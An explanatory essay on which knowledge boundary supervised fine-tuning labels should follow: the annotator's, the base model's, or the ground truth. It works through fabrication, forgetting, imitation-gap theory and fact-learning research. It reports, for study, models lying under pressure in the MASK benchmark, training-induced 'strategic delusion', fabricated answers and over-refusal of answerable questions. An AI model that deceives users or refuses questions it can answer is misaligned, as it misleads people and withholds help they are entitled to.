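# Whose Knowledge Boundary Should Supervised Fine-Tuning Data Be Labelled Against?

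## Fine-tuning labels and the three knowledge boundaries

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on pairs of prompts and answers to reproduce the answers. Each answer is a label, or target, and the person or other model that writes or approves it is the annotator.

The annotator's knowledge seldom matches what the model has learned, and both can be wrong. A developer therefore has to choose whether the labels should follow the annotator's knowledge, what the model had learned before fine-tuning, or the ground truth, which is the correct answer regardless of who knows it.

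The choice of boundary hardly matters for much fine-tuning data. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, separates requests that supply a text to work on ("summarize this"), requests for invention ("write a story"), and requests for facts that must come from the model's own memory. The choice matters mainly for the third kind, though the kinds overlap. For example, writing a haiku takes invention but also requires knowledge of the form.

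### How a base model gets its facts

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. During pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, across an enormous body of text, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts in this process because they improve its predictions. For example, a model that links France with Paris can better predict what comes after "the capital of France is" than one that has learned only that a city name should follow. Pretraining produces the base model, whose parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its weights, without looking anything up.

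In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on artificial biographies and tracked how it learned them. Each invented person had six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal predictor that knows those statistics but nothing about any individual. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. The model began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau. The researchers tested it on sentences worded differently from those in training, so a right answer meant that the model had stored the fact and not just a sentence containing it.

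They describe learning as a lossy compression of the training text, in which only some facts survive in the weights. They also found that the model made overconfident predictions about people absent from its data as soon as it began to learn about the people in it. A model can therefore make confident errors before any fine-tuning.

A base model may hold a fact and still answer questions about it poorly. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base wrote after "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly began with George W. Bush, but it had not learned to answer the question and stop, so it continued through the governor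 of Florida to an international convention on plant varieties.

### What fine-tuning does with a label

SFT supplies that habit. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the label, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. For one example, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

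Each term is small when the model already gives the label's next token a high probability, and large when it does not. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, as the RLHF Book notes, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman imagined a fine-tuning set containing the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". If the label is a single token, a base model that knows the film might give it a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. *Solo: A Star Wars Story* came out in 2018, so a base model whose pretraining text ends in 2016 might give the label a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6. Training pushes up the token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability,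 so the push is about ten times as strong for the model that doesn't know the film.

In both cases, training makes "Solo" more probable. The formula doesn't depend on whether the model already knew the fact, and Schulman saw a danger that this would teach models to guess. It also doesn't depend on whether the label is true. If the annotator had misremembered the film as *The Kessel Run*, training would have made that answer more probable in the same way.

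### Three boundaries

A knowledge boundary is the line between what a given person or model knows and what it does not.

The annotator's boundary is the most familiar of the three and the easiest to move. An annotator who has never heard of the film can look it up and then knows the title. The boundary therefore depends on how much time the developer pays for and which tools it allows. When the annotator is another model, as is common, that model has its own boundary.

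Researchers define the base model's boundary by a test because nobody can inspect it directly. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), a fact lies inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording of the question. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), calls this kind of boundary "parametric" and distinguishes it from an "outward" boundary, which contains only the facts that the model gets right under every wording tested. Suppose a model answers "Solo" to Schulman's question but names the wrong film when someone asks which *Star Wars* film Ron Howard directed. The fact is then inside the first boundary and outside the second. (A model could also answer Schulman's question without knowing the fact, by guessing the title from the name Han Solo.) Whether a fact counts as "known" or "unknown" therefore depends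 on the model and the test used.

Whatever the test, ordinary question sets and labels often seem to go beyond what the model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) classed a fact as unknown if repeated sampling never produced the right answer. By that definition, 36 percent of the questions in a large trivia-style collection were unknown to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split crowd-written answers into single claims and found that Qwen3-4B-Base, a much smaller model, could not consistently recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge.

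The last boundary is the ground truth, or whatever is correct. Its practical limit is what the survey calls the universal boundary, everything humans know. None of the three boundaries has to contain another, because annotators misremember and, as Becker and colleagues point out, a base model can store false beliefs as well as true ones.

### Where the standards disagree

Each boundary gives a standard for writing labels. Under the annotator standard, the label is the answer if the annotator knows it, and otherwise an abstention such as "I don't know". The base-model standard is the same, except that it depends on whether the base model knows the answer. Under the ground-truth standard, the label is always the correct answer, and an annotator who doesn't know it must find it.

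The table applies them to Schulman's question. "Knows" here means having the correct answer.

| Annotator | Base model | Annotator standard | Base-model standard | Ground-truth standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows | knows | "Solo" | "Solo" | "Solo" |
| knows | does not know | "Solo" | "I don't know" | "Solo" |
| does not know | knows | "I don't know" | "Solo" | "Solo" |
| does not know | does not know | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "Solo" |

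Only when both know the title do all three standards give the same label. (A question that no human can answer is a separate case, since there even the ground-truth standard has no answer to offer.)

When the annotator knows the film and the model does not, only the base-model standard requires the annotator to withhold a correct answer. Schulman worried about this case, and most of the experiments concern it.

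The reverse case gets less attention. If the annotator has never heard of the film and writes "I don't know", the model learns to abstain on a question it could have answered, which is called over-refusal. Goldberg expected this in models trained on another model's outputs, because the copy would learn the original's abstentions along with its answers. The other two standards avoid the problem but take more work, because an annotator who doesn't know the title has to check whether the model's "Solo" is right.

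When neither the annotator nor the base model knows the answer, labelling against either one's knowledge produces an abstention. Under the ground-truth standard, the annotator must research the answer, and the resulting label is outside the model's knowledge.

False beliefs complicate both the annotator and base-model standards. Under the annotator standard, an annotator who is mistakenly sure that the film was called *The Kessel Run* will write that down. If the base model has the same false belief, a label that matches it will be faithful to the model but false. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, so only true answers can count as "known". The base-model standard is most defensible when used this way, to choose among true answers.

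### Four ways to treat an example the model cannot answer

Suppose a developer has a correct label but finds that the base model doesn't know the answer. The developer can keep the example, which the ground-truth standard requires and which happens by default when nobody tests the model. The developer can also drop it, which avoids training the model towards an answer it doesn't have but gives it no practice with questions of that sort. A third option is to change the label from "Solo" to "I don't know", which gives that practice but risks over-refusal, where the model also abstains on questions it could have answered. Gekhman and colleagues tried all three options on short factual questions.

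Longer labels allow a fourth treatment, which is to remove only the claims that the base model doesn't know. For example, a label for the prompt "Tell me about the Han Solo film" might state that the film is called *Solo: A Star Wars Story*, that Ron Howard directed it and that Alden Ehrenreich played the lead. If the base model can recall the title and the director but not the actor, the developer can rewrite the label to leave the actor out. Becker and colleagues build their fine-tuning data this way, aiming to keep every claim in a label within the base model's knowledge, and they call SFT on such labels knowledge-aligned. If too little remains to answer the prompt, the rewritten label can become a refusal, so rewriting a one-word label like "Solo" has the same result as relabelling it.

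### Fabrication and forgetting

Studies of these treatments mostly report their results as an increase or decrease in "hallucination", a word that covers two different failures. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers Schulman's question with *The Kessel Run*. If the base model never knew the title, this is fabrication, a confident false statement about something the model does not know. If the base model used to answer "Solo", it is factual forgetting, the loss of a correct answer after fine-tuning. The output is the same in both cases, so only testing the model before fine-tuning can distinguish them.

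In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" only for forgetting, not for errors due to gaps in pretraining. Becker and colleagues count any generated claim that contradicts the facts, so their figures include both. Gekhman and colleagues use accuracy on test questions as their proxy for hallucination, and accuracy can fall only on questions that the model would otherwise have got right. More fabrication on questions that the model can't answer would not lower accuracy, because an invented answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

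"Forgetting" in this sense describes the model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether the fact is gone from the weights or is still there but the model guesses instead of recalling it.

### Scores in place of labels

Reinforcement learning, which usually follows SFT, does not give the model a label to copy. The model writes its own answer, a scorer rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks the result, or what Lambert describes as a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences. If asked about the Han Solo film several times, a model might answer "Solo", *The Kessel Run* and "I don't know", and a scorer could rate the first highly, the second badly and the third in between. The scorer needs the correct title to do this, but does not need to know whether the model knew it. Human raters do not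 always have what they need to verify a statement, as Schulman acknowledged in the same talk, so gaps in a scorer's knowledge can limit reinforcement learning, much as gaps in an annotator's knowledge limit SFT.

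## The case for labelling against what the base model knows

SFT is a form of behavior cloning, learning by imitating a demonstrator's actions. The argument for the base-model standard is that imitation goes wrong when the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't, even if every demonstration is correct.

### Imitating someone who knows more

An annotator who knows the title of the Han Solo film writes it down without hedging, and would have done the same whatever the title was. Write $h$ for the information that the annotator has and the model lacks, which here is the title. The model sees only the prompt $x$, so its best prediction of the annotator's answer $y$ is an average over the possibilities:

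$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

Here $P(h \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to each possible title, and $P(y \mid x, h)$ is the probability that the annotator would write $y$ if $h$ were the title. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to *The Kessel Run*, 0.3 to *Solo* and 0.2 to *Smuggler*. A perfect imitator then gives those answers with the same probabilities. It never answers "I don't know", because the annotator wouldn't have written that in any of these cases.

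Sampling from this sum is equivalent to guessing a title at random, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and then answering as if the model had seen that guess confirmed. Fitting the annotator's labels more closely can't fix this, because the average is already the best fit for a model that sees only the prompt. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved the averaging result for agents that learn to act by copying a teacher.

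The same reasoning applies to clarifying questions that a model should ask. Someone who already knows which of two files a colleague means has no reason to ask. A model trained on that person's conversations will ask just as rarely, and when it doesn't know which file the user means, it will pick one.

A developer could in principle avoid all this by putting everything the annotator knew into the prompt, but people rely on a lot of background that they never state. When the prompt leaves some of it out, the model fills the gap with a guess that reads like an informed answer, so the developer can't tell that anything was missing.

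Greater capability doesn't remove the problem either, because imitation training rewards a model for resembling the demonstrator, not for having confidence that matches its own accuracy. A model that was superhuman overall might still know less than its demonstrators in some areas, and there it would guess. Where it knew more, it would ask for information it didn't need. The problem can arise even when the model and the demonstrator have the same information but differ in skill. A person who is good at mental arithmetic uses a calculator only for long sums, and a model that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely.

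### Schulman's and Goldberg's version

Schulman applied the argument to fine-tuning data in his April 2023 talk. As The Decoder reports, he described the base model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. If the prompt asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the label is "Sci-Fi", the fact is already in the graph, so the model learns to output what is there. If the fact is missing, the model learns to output an answer anyway. Schulman predicted that smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones would hallucinate more, because more of the labels would lie outside their smaller graphs. The Alpaca recipe trains a model this way, using answers from an OpenAI model.

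Goldberg wrote the argument up in the same month and separated two cases. When the model knows the answer, the label pushes it to connect the question with what it has stored and, with luck, to do the same on similar questions. When the model doesn't know the answer, it may simply memorise the pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not much use, since the training is meant to improve answers to questions outside the training set. If the model instead generalises from the example, it learns to make up plausible answers, because the example contains no other general lesson.

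This argument shows what a model would learn if it generalised from such examples, but only experiments can show how often it does so instead of memorising them. Goldberg therefore overstates the case in writing that the argument "provably holds", unlike other arguments for reinforcement learning.

Schulman thought that labels should ideally reflect the network's knowledge, but annotators usually can't see what the network knows. Both men therefore preferred reinforcement learning, and neither concluded that developers should relabel their data. The case for the base-model standard depends on their diagnosis and on a claim they did not make, that developers can test a model's knowledge well enough to write labels that match it.

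### One hundred questions

Suppose the base model knows the answers to 60 of 100 factual questions. An annotator labels many similar questions, giving the answer when they know it and "I don't know" otherwise. Assume that nothing in a question reveals whether the annotator knows the answer, and that the annotator's knowledge gaps are unrelated to the model's. When the model is fine-tuned to imitate these labels, it can then learn only how often the annotator abstains.

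If the annotator knows 95 percent of the answers, the imitator answers 95 percent of all questions, including 38 of the 40 it doesn't know. If the annotator knows 30 percent, the imitator abstains on 70 percent of questions, including 42 of the 60 it does know. Every guess counts as wrong in the table. The last column shows the result that labelling against the base model's knowledge is meant to produce.

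| | Annotator knows 95 | Annotator knows 30 | Labels match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows and answers | 57 | 18 | 60 |
| Model knows but abstains (over-refusal) | 3 | 42 | 0 |
| Model doesn't know but answers (fabrication) | 38 | 12 | 0 |
| Model doesn't know and abstains | 2 | 28 | 40 |

The imitator fabricates far less with the cautious annotator, but its answers are no more reliable. With either annotator, 60 percent of its answers are correct, which is the share of questions it knows. Its abstentions are unrelated to what it knows, so the fact that it answered gives a user no reason to trust the answer.

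The assumption that the gaps are unrelated is unrealistic, because obscure facts tend to be obscure to everyone. At the opposite extreme, the two sets of gaps overlap as much as possible, and the imitator can predict exactly which questions the annotator would skip. The better-informed annotator's five abstentions then all fall on questions the model doesn't know, which still leaves 35 fabrications. The less-informed annotator's 30 answers all fall on questions the model knows, so fabrication disappears, but the model still abstains on 30 questions it could have answered. Shared obscurity therefore helps a lot when the model knows more than its annotator, but very little when it knows less.

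An annotator with a search engine and plenty of time is close to the first column, or beyond it. An annotator who labels data from memory for a very large model may be closer to the second.

### Honesty about one's own knowledge

A separate argument is based on honesty. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) say that an assistant should be calibrated, so that it is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence. They add that it should be honest about its own capabilities and knowledge, and that imitating the responses of "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough. An expert's "I'm not sure" reports the limits of the expert's knowledge, so a model that copies the expert can deny knowledge it has or claim knowledge it lacks. One of their examples is a model that implies it can book a flight, which may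 be true of the people whose text it learned from.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $k(x)$ be $1$ if the model knows the answer to question $x$ and $-1$ if it doesn't. Let $c(x,y)$ be $1$ if the response $y$ is correct, $0$ if it is wrong and $-1$ if it is an admission of ignorance. The response counts as honest when

$$k(x)\cdot c(x,y) = 1$$

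This holds in two situations, a correct answer to a known question and an "I don't know" to an unknown one. A lucky guess fails, because $k$ is $-1$ and $c$ is $1$. (In practice Yang and colleagues estimate $k$ from how often the model answers correctly.)

They contrast honesty with harmlessness. People commonly decide what counts as harmful, and they can apply that standard to a response whichever model wrote it. But what counts as known depends on the model. The same "I don't know" can be honest from a small model and dishonest from a large one, so annotators can't write honest labels without information about the model that will be trained on them.

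This argument doesn't depend on SFT raising error rates, since a model that copied an annotator's abstentions would misreport its own knowledge either way. But the definition applies to the model after training, while the base-model standard matches labels to what the model knew before training. If training on the label "Solo" teaches the model the title, answering "Solo" becomes honest. The honesty argument therefore supports withholding the title only if SFT would teach the model to give such answers without teaching it the facts.

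### What better-informed teachers leave out

The same problem had already come up in imitation learning for robots and game-playing agents, where developers often give the teacher information that the student won't have. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. Opening the first earns 1 point but requires a code that the agent must discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one chosen at random each time earns 2 points, and each of the remaining two loses 2 points. A teacher that knows which door earns 2 points opens it immediately, but a student that copies the teacher without this knowledge opens one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average.

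The student would do better with the coded door, but it can't learn this by imitation because the teacher never uses that door. Similarly, "I don't know" is the right response only for someone who lacks the answer, so a well-informed annotator rarely needs to write it in fine-tuning data. Weihs and colleagues propose that a student should imitate the teacher only where it could reproduce the teacher's action from its own observations, and should learn from rewards elsewhere. Applied to facts, the rule about when to imitate is very close to labelling against what the base model knows. Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call teachers "impossibly good" when their extra information lets them do better than any student could without it.

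*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what can happen after a model guesses. In its example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert has been told which is which. In the records used to train the model, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as the expert's, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half.

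A language model is exposed to this because it predicts each word from text that includes the words it has already written. After writing that the film was called *The Kessel Run*, it would continue as a knowledgeable writer would after that sentence, perhaps by naming a director. Ortega and colleagues argue that recorded demonstrations alone can't in general fix this, however many there are, because the recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the learner's own choice. They also note that the effect is small when the context reveals most of what the expert knew, as a request to summarise a supplied article usually does.

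### Evidence from models that copied an informed teacher

Several experiments from 2026 test the argument on language models by varying what the teacher has seen. The closest to ordinary SFT is by Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions to mathematics problems, once unaided and once with a correct solution in the prompt, then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the original model scored 54.8 percent. The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 51.0 percent, and the copy trained on solutions written with a correct one in the prompt scored 20.2 percent.

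Every label in both sets was correct, and the same model had written them all. On 100 problems, the unaided responses contained an average of about 180 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", and the guided ones about 9. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on the guided labels taught the model a confident style that only makes sense for a writer who has seen the solution. However, the guided labels were also about a sixth as long, so the fine-tuned model may have lost useful reasoning steps along with the expressions of doubt.

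The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies versions in which the teacher is the same model with extra help, such as a worked solution. After one such method, Qwen3-8B had copied some of its teacher's certainty, as the argument predicts, and its average stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.90 to 0.97. But its accuracy rose more, from 31 to 49 percent, so its overconfidence, the gap between the two, shrank from 59 percentage points to 48.

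Their remedy keeps the informed teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaces the stated confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that succeed. The model's average confidence then fell to 0.38, about 12 points below its accuracy. This usefully refines the base-model standard, because only the claim about knowledge has to match what the model knows, and the rest of the label can come from the better-informed teacher.

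Evidence from image models supports the prediction that imitators seek information too rarely. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen et al., 2026) examined four published student models that had learned from a teacher with an enlarged view of the relevant part of a picture. The students were given only the full picture and a tool for zooming in. Their shared base model used the tool on every question, while the students used it on 7 to 59 percent. The students also answered yes to false claims about pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the base model. When forced to zoom, a student still found the right region, so it had kept the ability to use the tool but used it less often.

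*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse, taking information away from the demonstrator. People played maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, and a learner that saw full images of the same games was trained to copy them. It did better on new mazes than a learner that had copied players with a full view. The same pattern held when people guided a robot arm to insert pegs without seeing the shape of the hole. In both tasks, a demonstrator who lacks information can still succeed by exploring, but an annotator who must answer a factual question from memory can't, so hiding the answer from them would mostly produce abstentions.

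Better-informed teachers don't always do harm. Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, used feedback from teachers with hidden information to improve language-model agents that never saw that information. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, studied two related methods and attribute most of the reported gains to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had, and little to the teacher's extra information. Both results are consistent with the averaging formula, which allows a student to learn whatever part of the teacher's behaviour doesn't depend on the hidden information. A gap in knowledge is therefore a poor reason to discard a whole demonstration.

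### What the argument needs

For factual questions, the argument holds only if models generalise from labels they couldn't have produced. The averaging formula describes an imitator that has matched the annotator's behaviour across the whole range of questions, but SFT uses a limited set of examples, which a large model may be able to memorise. One reader of Goldberg's note objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights adds the missing fact to its knowledge, much as pretraining does, and so doesn't teach it to lie.

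That may be right about the question in the training set, but Goldberg was worried about all the other questions. Pretraining isn't a safe comparison either, because the model that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies was already overconfident about people it had never encountered. Kaplan and colleagues offer a stronger challenge. They found that new facts cause almost no forgetting unless they resemble stored ones. However, this finding is about the loss of old knowledge and doesn't show whether models learn to fabricate.

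The proposed remedy also works only if the model has some internal signal of what it doesn't know that training can connect to the words "I don't know". Without one, matched labels would fail in the same way as the annotator's. In the example of 100 questions, the model would learn only that 40 percent of labels are abstentions. It would abstain on 24 of the 60 questions it knows and answer 24 of the 40 it doesn't, and its answers would still be right only 60 percent of the time.

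There is reason to think such a signal exists. Schulman said models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a model's internal activations and its answers to questions about its own certainty both help predict whether it is right. Matched labels can help even if the signal is imperfect, but any error in it leads to fabrication or over-refusal. The signal is also likely to be weakest where a model is confidently wrong, because a false belief may produce the same internal signs as a true one.

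## The case for labelling with the true answer

The basic argument for the ground-truth standard is that someone who asks a factual question usually wants to know about the world, so an answer that accurately reflects what a model has learned helps them only if what it learned is true. Under this standard, the label for Schulman's question is "Solo" whatever the base model has learned.

### Truthfulness and honesty

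Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest system states only what it believes. They add a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are all true. For every statement $S$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\\
\text{Honest:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\\
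\text{Undeluded:}\quad & \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)
\end{aligned}$$

Honesty makes a model truthful only if its beliefs are also true. A model that believes the Han Solo film was called *The Kessel Run* can honestly give that answer and still mislead the user.

Evans and colleagues recommend that standards for AI systems target truthfulness. An evaluator can test it by comparing a statement with the world, without having to define what it means for a model to believe something. A standard that enforced only honesty would also leave a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a model can get both rewards by coming to believe the statement. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion" and warn that a developer could induce it deliberately.

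They were writing about the statements of deployed systems, but the distinction also applies to labels. It counts against any label that repeats a false belief, but not against "I don't know", because a system that declines to answer states no falsehood. Truthfulness alone therefore doesn't justify the label "Solo", which also requires their further aim that a system should be likely to state a truth when someone asks for it.

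The model's knowledge also matters under the standard they propose, which forbids "negligent" falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. An invented film title would probably count as negligent if current models can tell when they are guessing.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. One kind of pressure prompt, according to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), supplies a draft that contains falsehoods and asks the model to continue it. The researchers also ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms,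 and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They measure honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

None of the 30 models tested, all from early 2025 or before, was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 percent and Grok 2 in 63 percent. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scores are out of date, but they show that a model can gain true beliefs without becoming more honest. Fine-tuning on true answers could therefore improve accuracy without improving honesty.

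MASK can't show whether such a set also teaches models to guess. If a model gives a different film title each time someone asks neutrally, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, each of those invented titles would be dishonest.

### Correcting false beliefs

Base models learn misconceptions along with facts. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3 would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If a developer used such a model's own answers as labels, SFT would reinforce the error.

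Becker and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called FLAME, which replaces human-written answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. With human-written labels, outside evidence supported 76.6 percent of the fine-tuned model's claims in descriptions of varied subjects and 36.0 percent in biographies. With the model's own answers as labels, the figures were 73.0 and 34.0 percent. When the researchers first removed claims from these answers that Wikipedia didn't support and had another model rewrite the rest, the figures rose to 79.2 and 37.8 percent. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, also found FLAME slightly worse than ordinary SFT, using a different base model. The false claims in self-written labels include guesses as well as settled beliefs, so these results don't show how much harm the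 settled beliefs do.

This argument is weaker against a base-model standard that counts only correct answers as known, but that standard still doesn't correct the false belief. If the model is confident in the wrong title, it fails the knowledge test and its label becomes "I don't know". At best, it learns to withhold the mistake. It may also learn to abstain when its internal signals indicate that it knows the answer, which would encourage over-refusal on other questions. The label "Solo" at least pushes the model towards the right title.

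### Labels that outlast the model

"I don't know" may be the right label for a base model whose pretraining text ends in 2016, but the same label would teach a successor trained on text from 2020 to over-refuse. The boundary also depends on the model's size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimate that a fully trained model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

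Labels that match one model's knowledge have to be redone for the next model. Becker and colleagues made separate versions of the same data for the two base models they studied. A true answer stays correct for both models unless the fact changes, as when a country gets a new president.

A true answer is also more useful to store. A developer who has recorded "Solo" can test any new model against it and substitute "I don't know" if the model fails, or use it to score the model's own answers. If the developer had kept only "I don't know", they would have to research the title again. This is a strong reason to collect true answers, but not necessarily to train every model on all of them.

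### Facts the base model lacks

Some products need facts that the base model doesn't have. If an assistant for financial analysts answered "I don't know" to most questions about company reports, it would be honest but of little use.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model devise its own ways of studying a set of documents and then trained on the material it produced. On FinanceBench, a test about financial documents, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 26 percent of questions correctly, against about 10 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same sources. On hard factual questions based on Wikipedia, it scored 66 percent, against about 16 percent. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) likewise reports that adding text on a specialised subject to pretraining greatly reduced hallucination in that subject.

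A developer could instead retrieve the relevant document and put it in the prompt. The model then answers from the supplied text, so the choice of knowledge boundary hardly matters. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or further pretraining over SFT for adding knowledge. Given a score of 26 percent, many developers of financial tools would probably do better with retrieval, so this argument for true labels applies mainly where retrieval is impractical.

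### Does training on an answer teach the fact?

The case for true labels would be much stronger if training on "Solo" taught the model the title. Readers raised this objection under Goldberg's note. One of them, posting as KastanDay, thought Schulman's argument held only for fine-tuning that adjusts a model's last few layers and leaves its stored facts unchanged.

SFT changes the weights in much the same way as pretraining, but the amount and variety of evidence differ. Pretraining text may mention a well-known film thousands of times in different ways, while a fine-tuning set may contain its title once, as the answer to one question.

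Variety in how the pretraining text presents a fact matters a great deal. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, so the model had practised the question format but not the particular answers. With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which differed in wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6 percent correctly. Repetition did not have the same effect, since a larger model that trained on each single biography 1,350 times still got almost no answers right.

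To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal activations. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the classifiers could rarely predict a person's employer until just before the text named it. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, not to the person's name, so a question containing only the name didn't lead to the answer. When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly every attribute before the text had stated any of them.

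The number of exposures also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) needed about 1,000 exposures per fact for their models to store 2 bits per parameter, and 100 exposures gave about half that. These figures describe how efficiently training fills a model's capacity, so they aren't a minimum for learning one fact, and there may be no such minimum. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that "learned" may have no clear yes-or-no definition, and instead measures how recall changes with the number of exposures.

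SFT can teach a model new facts if the training data is varied enough. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training data repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats, while the other contained 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and practical consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on the varied examples answered 46 percent of new questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 1 percent for the model trained on the repeated statements.

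In a further experiment, whether the model retained a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. Using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the original fact made no clear difference. Training on bare labels can therefore reduce accuracy on earlier facts, even those the developer taught well.

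The readers' objection is right in principle, but it doesn't hold for ordinary fine-tuning data. A single question and answer is close to the worst way to teach a fact, and even with 24 examples per fact, the model got more than half of the questions about earlier facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues also found that models learn unknown examples slowly during SFT. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on data about new people quickly damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones, and mixing old data back in only partly helped. Kaplan and colleagues report better results with self-distillation.

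Researchers are still trying to add knowledge during SFT, for example by controlling how synthetic training data is distributed (*Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, 2026).

### Teaching the facts first

A developer can also teach the model the facts before SFT, so that it already knows the true answers when it is trained on them. One way is continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on documents that contain the facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this is ineffective when the set of documents is small. Its solution is to have a model generate a larger and more varied set from the original documents and train on that. In *SPA* (2026), a model trained on five synthetic texts for each of 200 Wikipedia passages answered 58.2 percent of questions about them without access to the passages. With 27 texts per passage, it answered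 70.7 percent.

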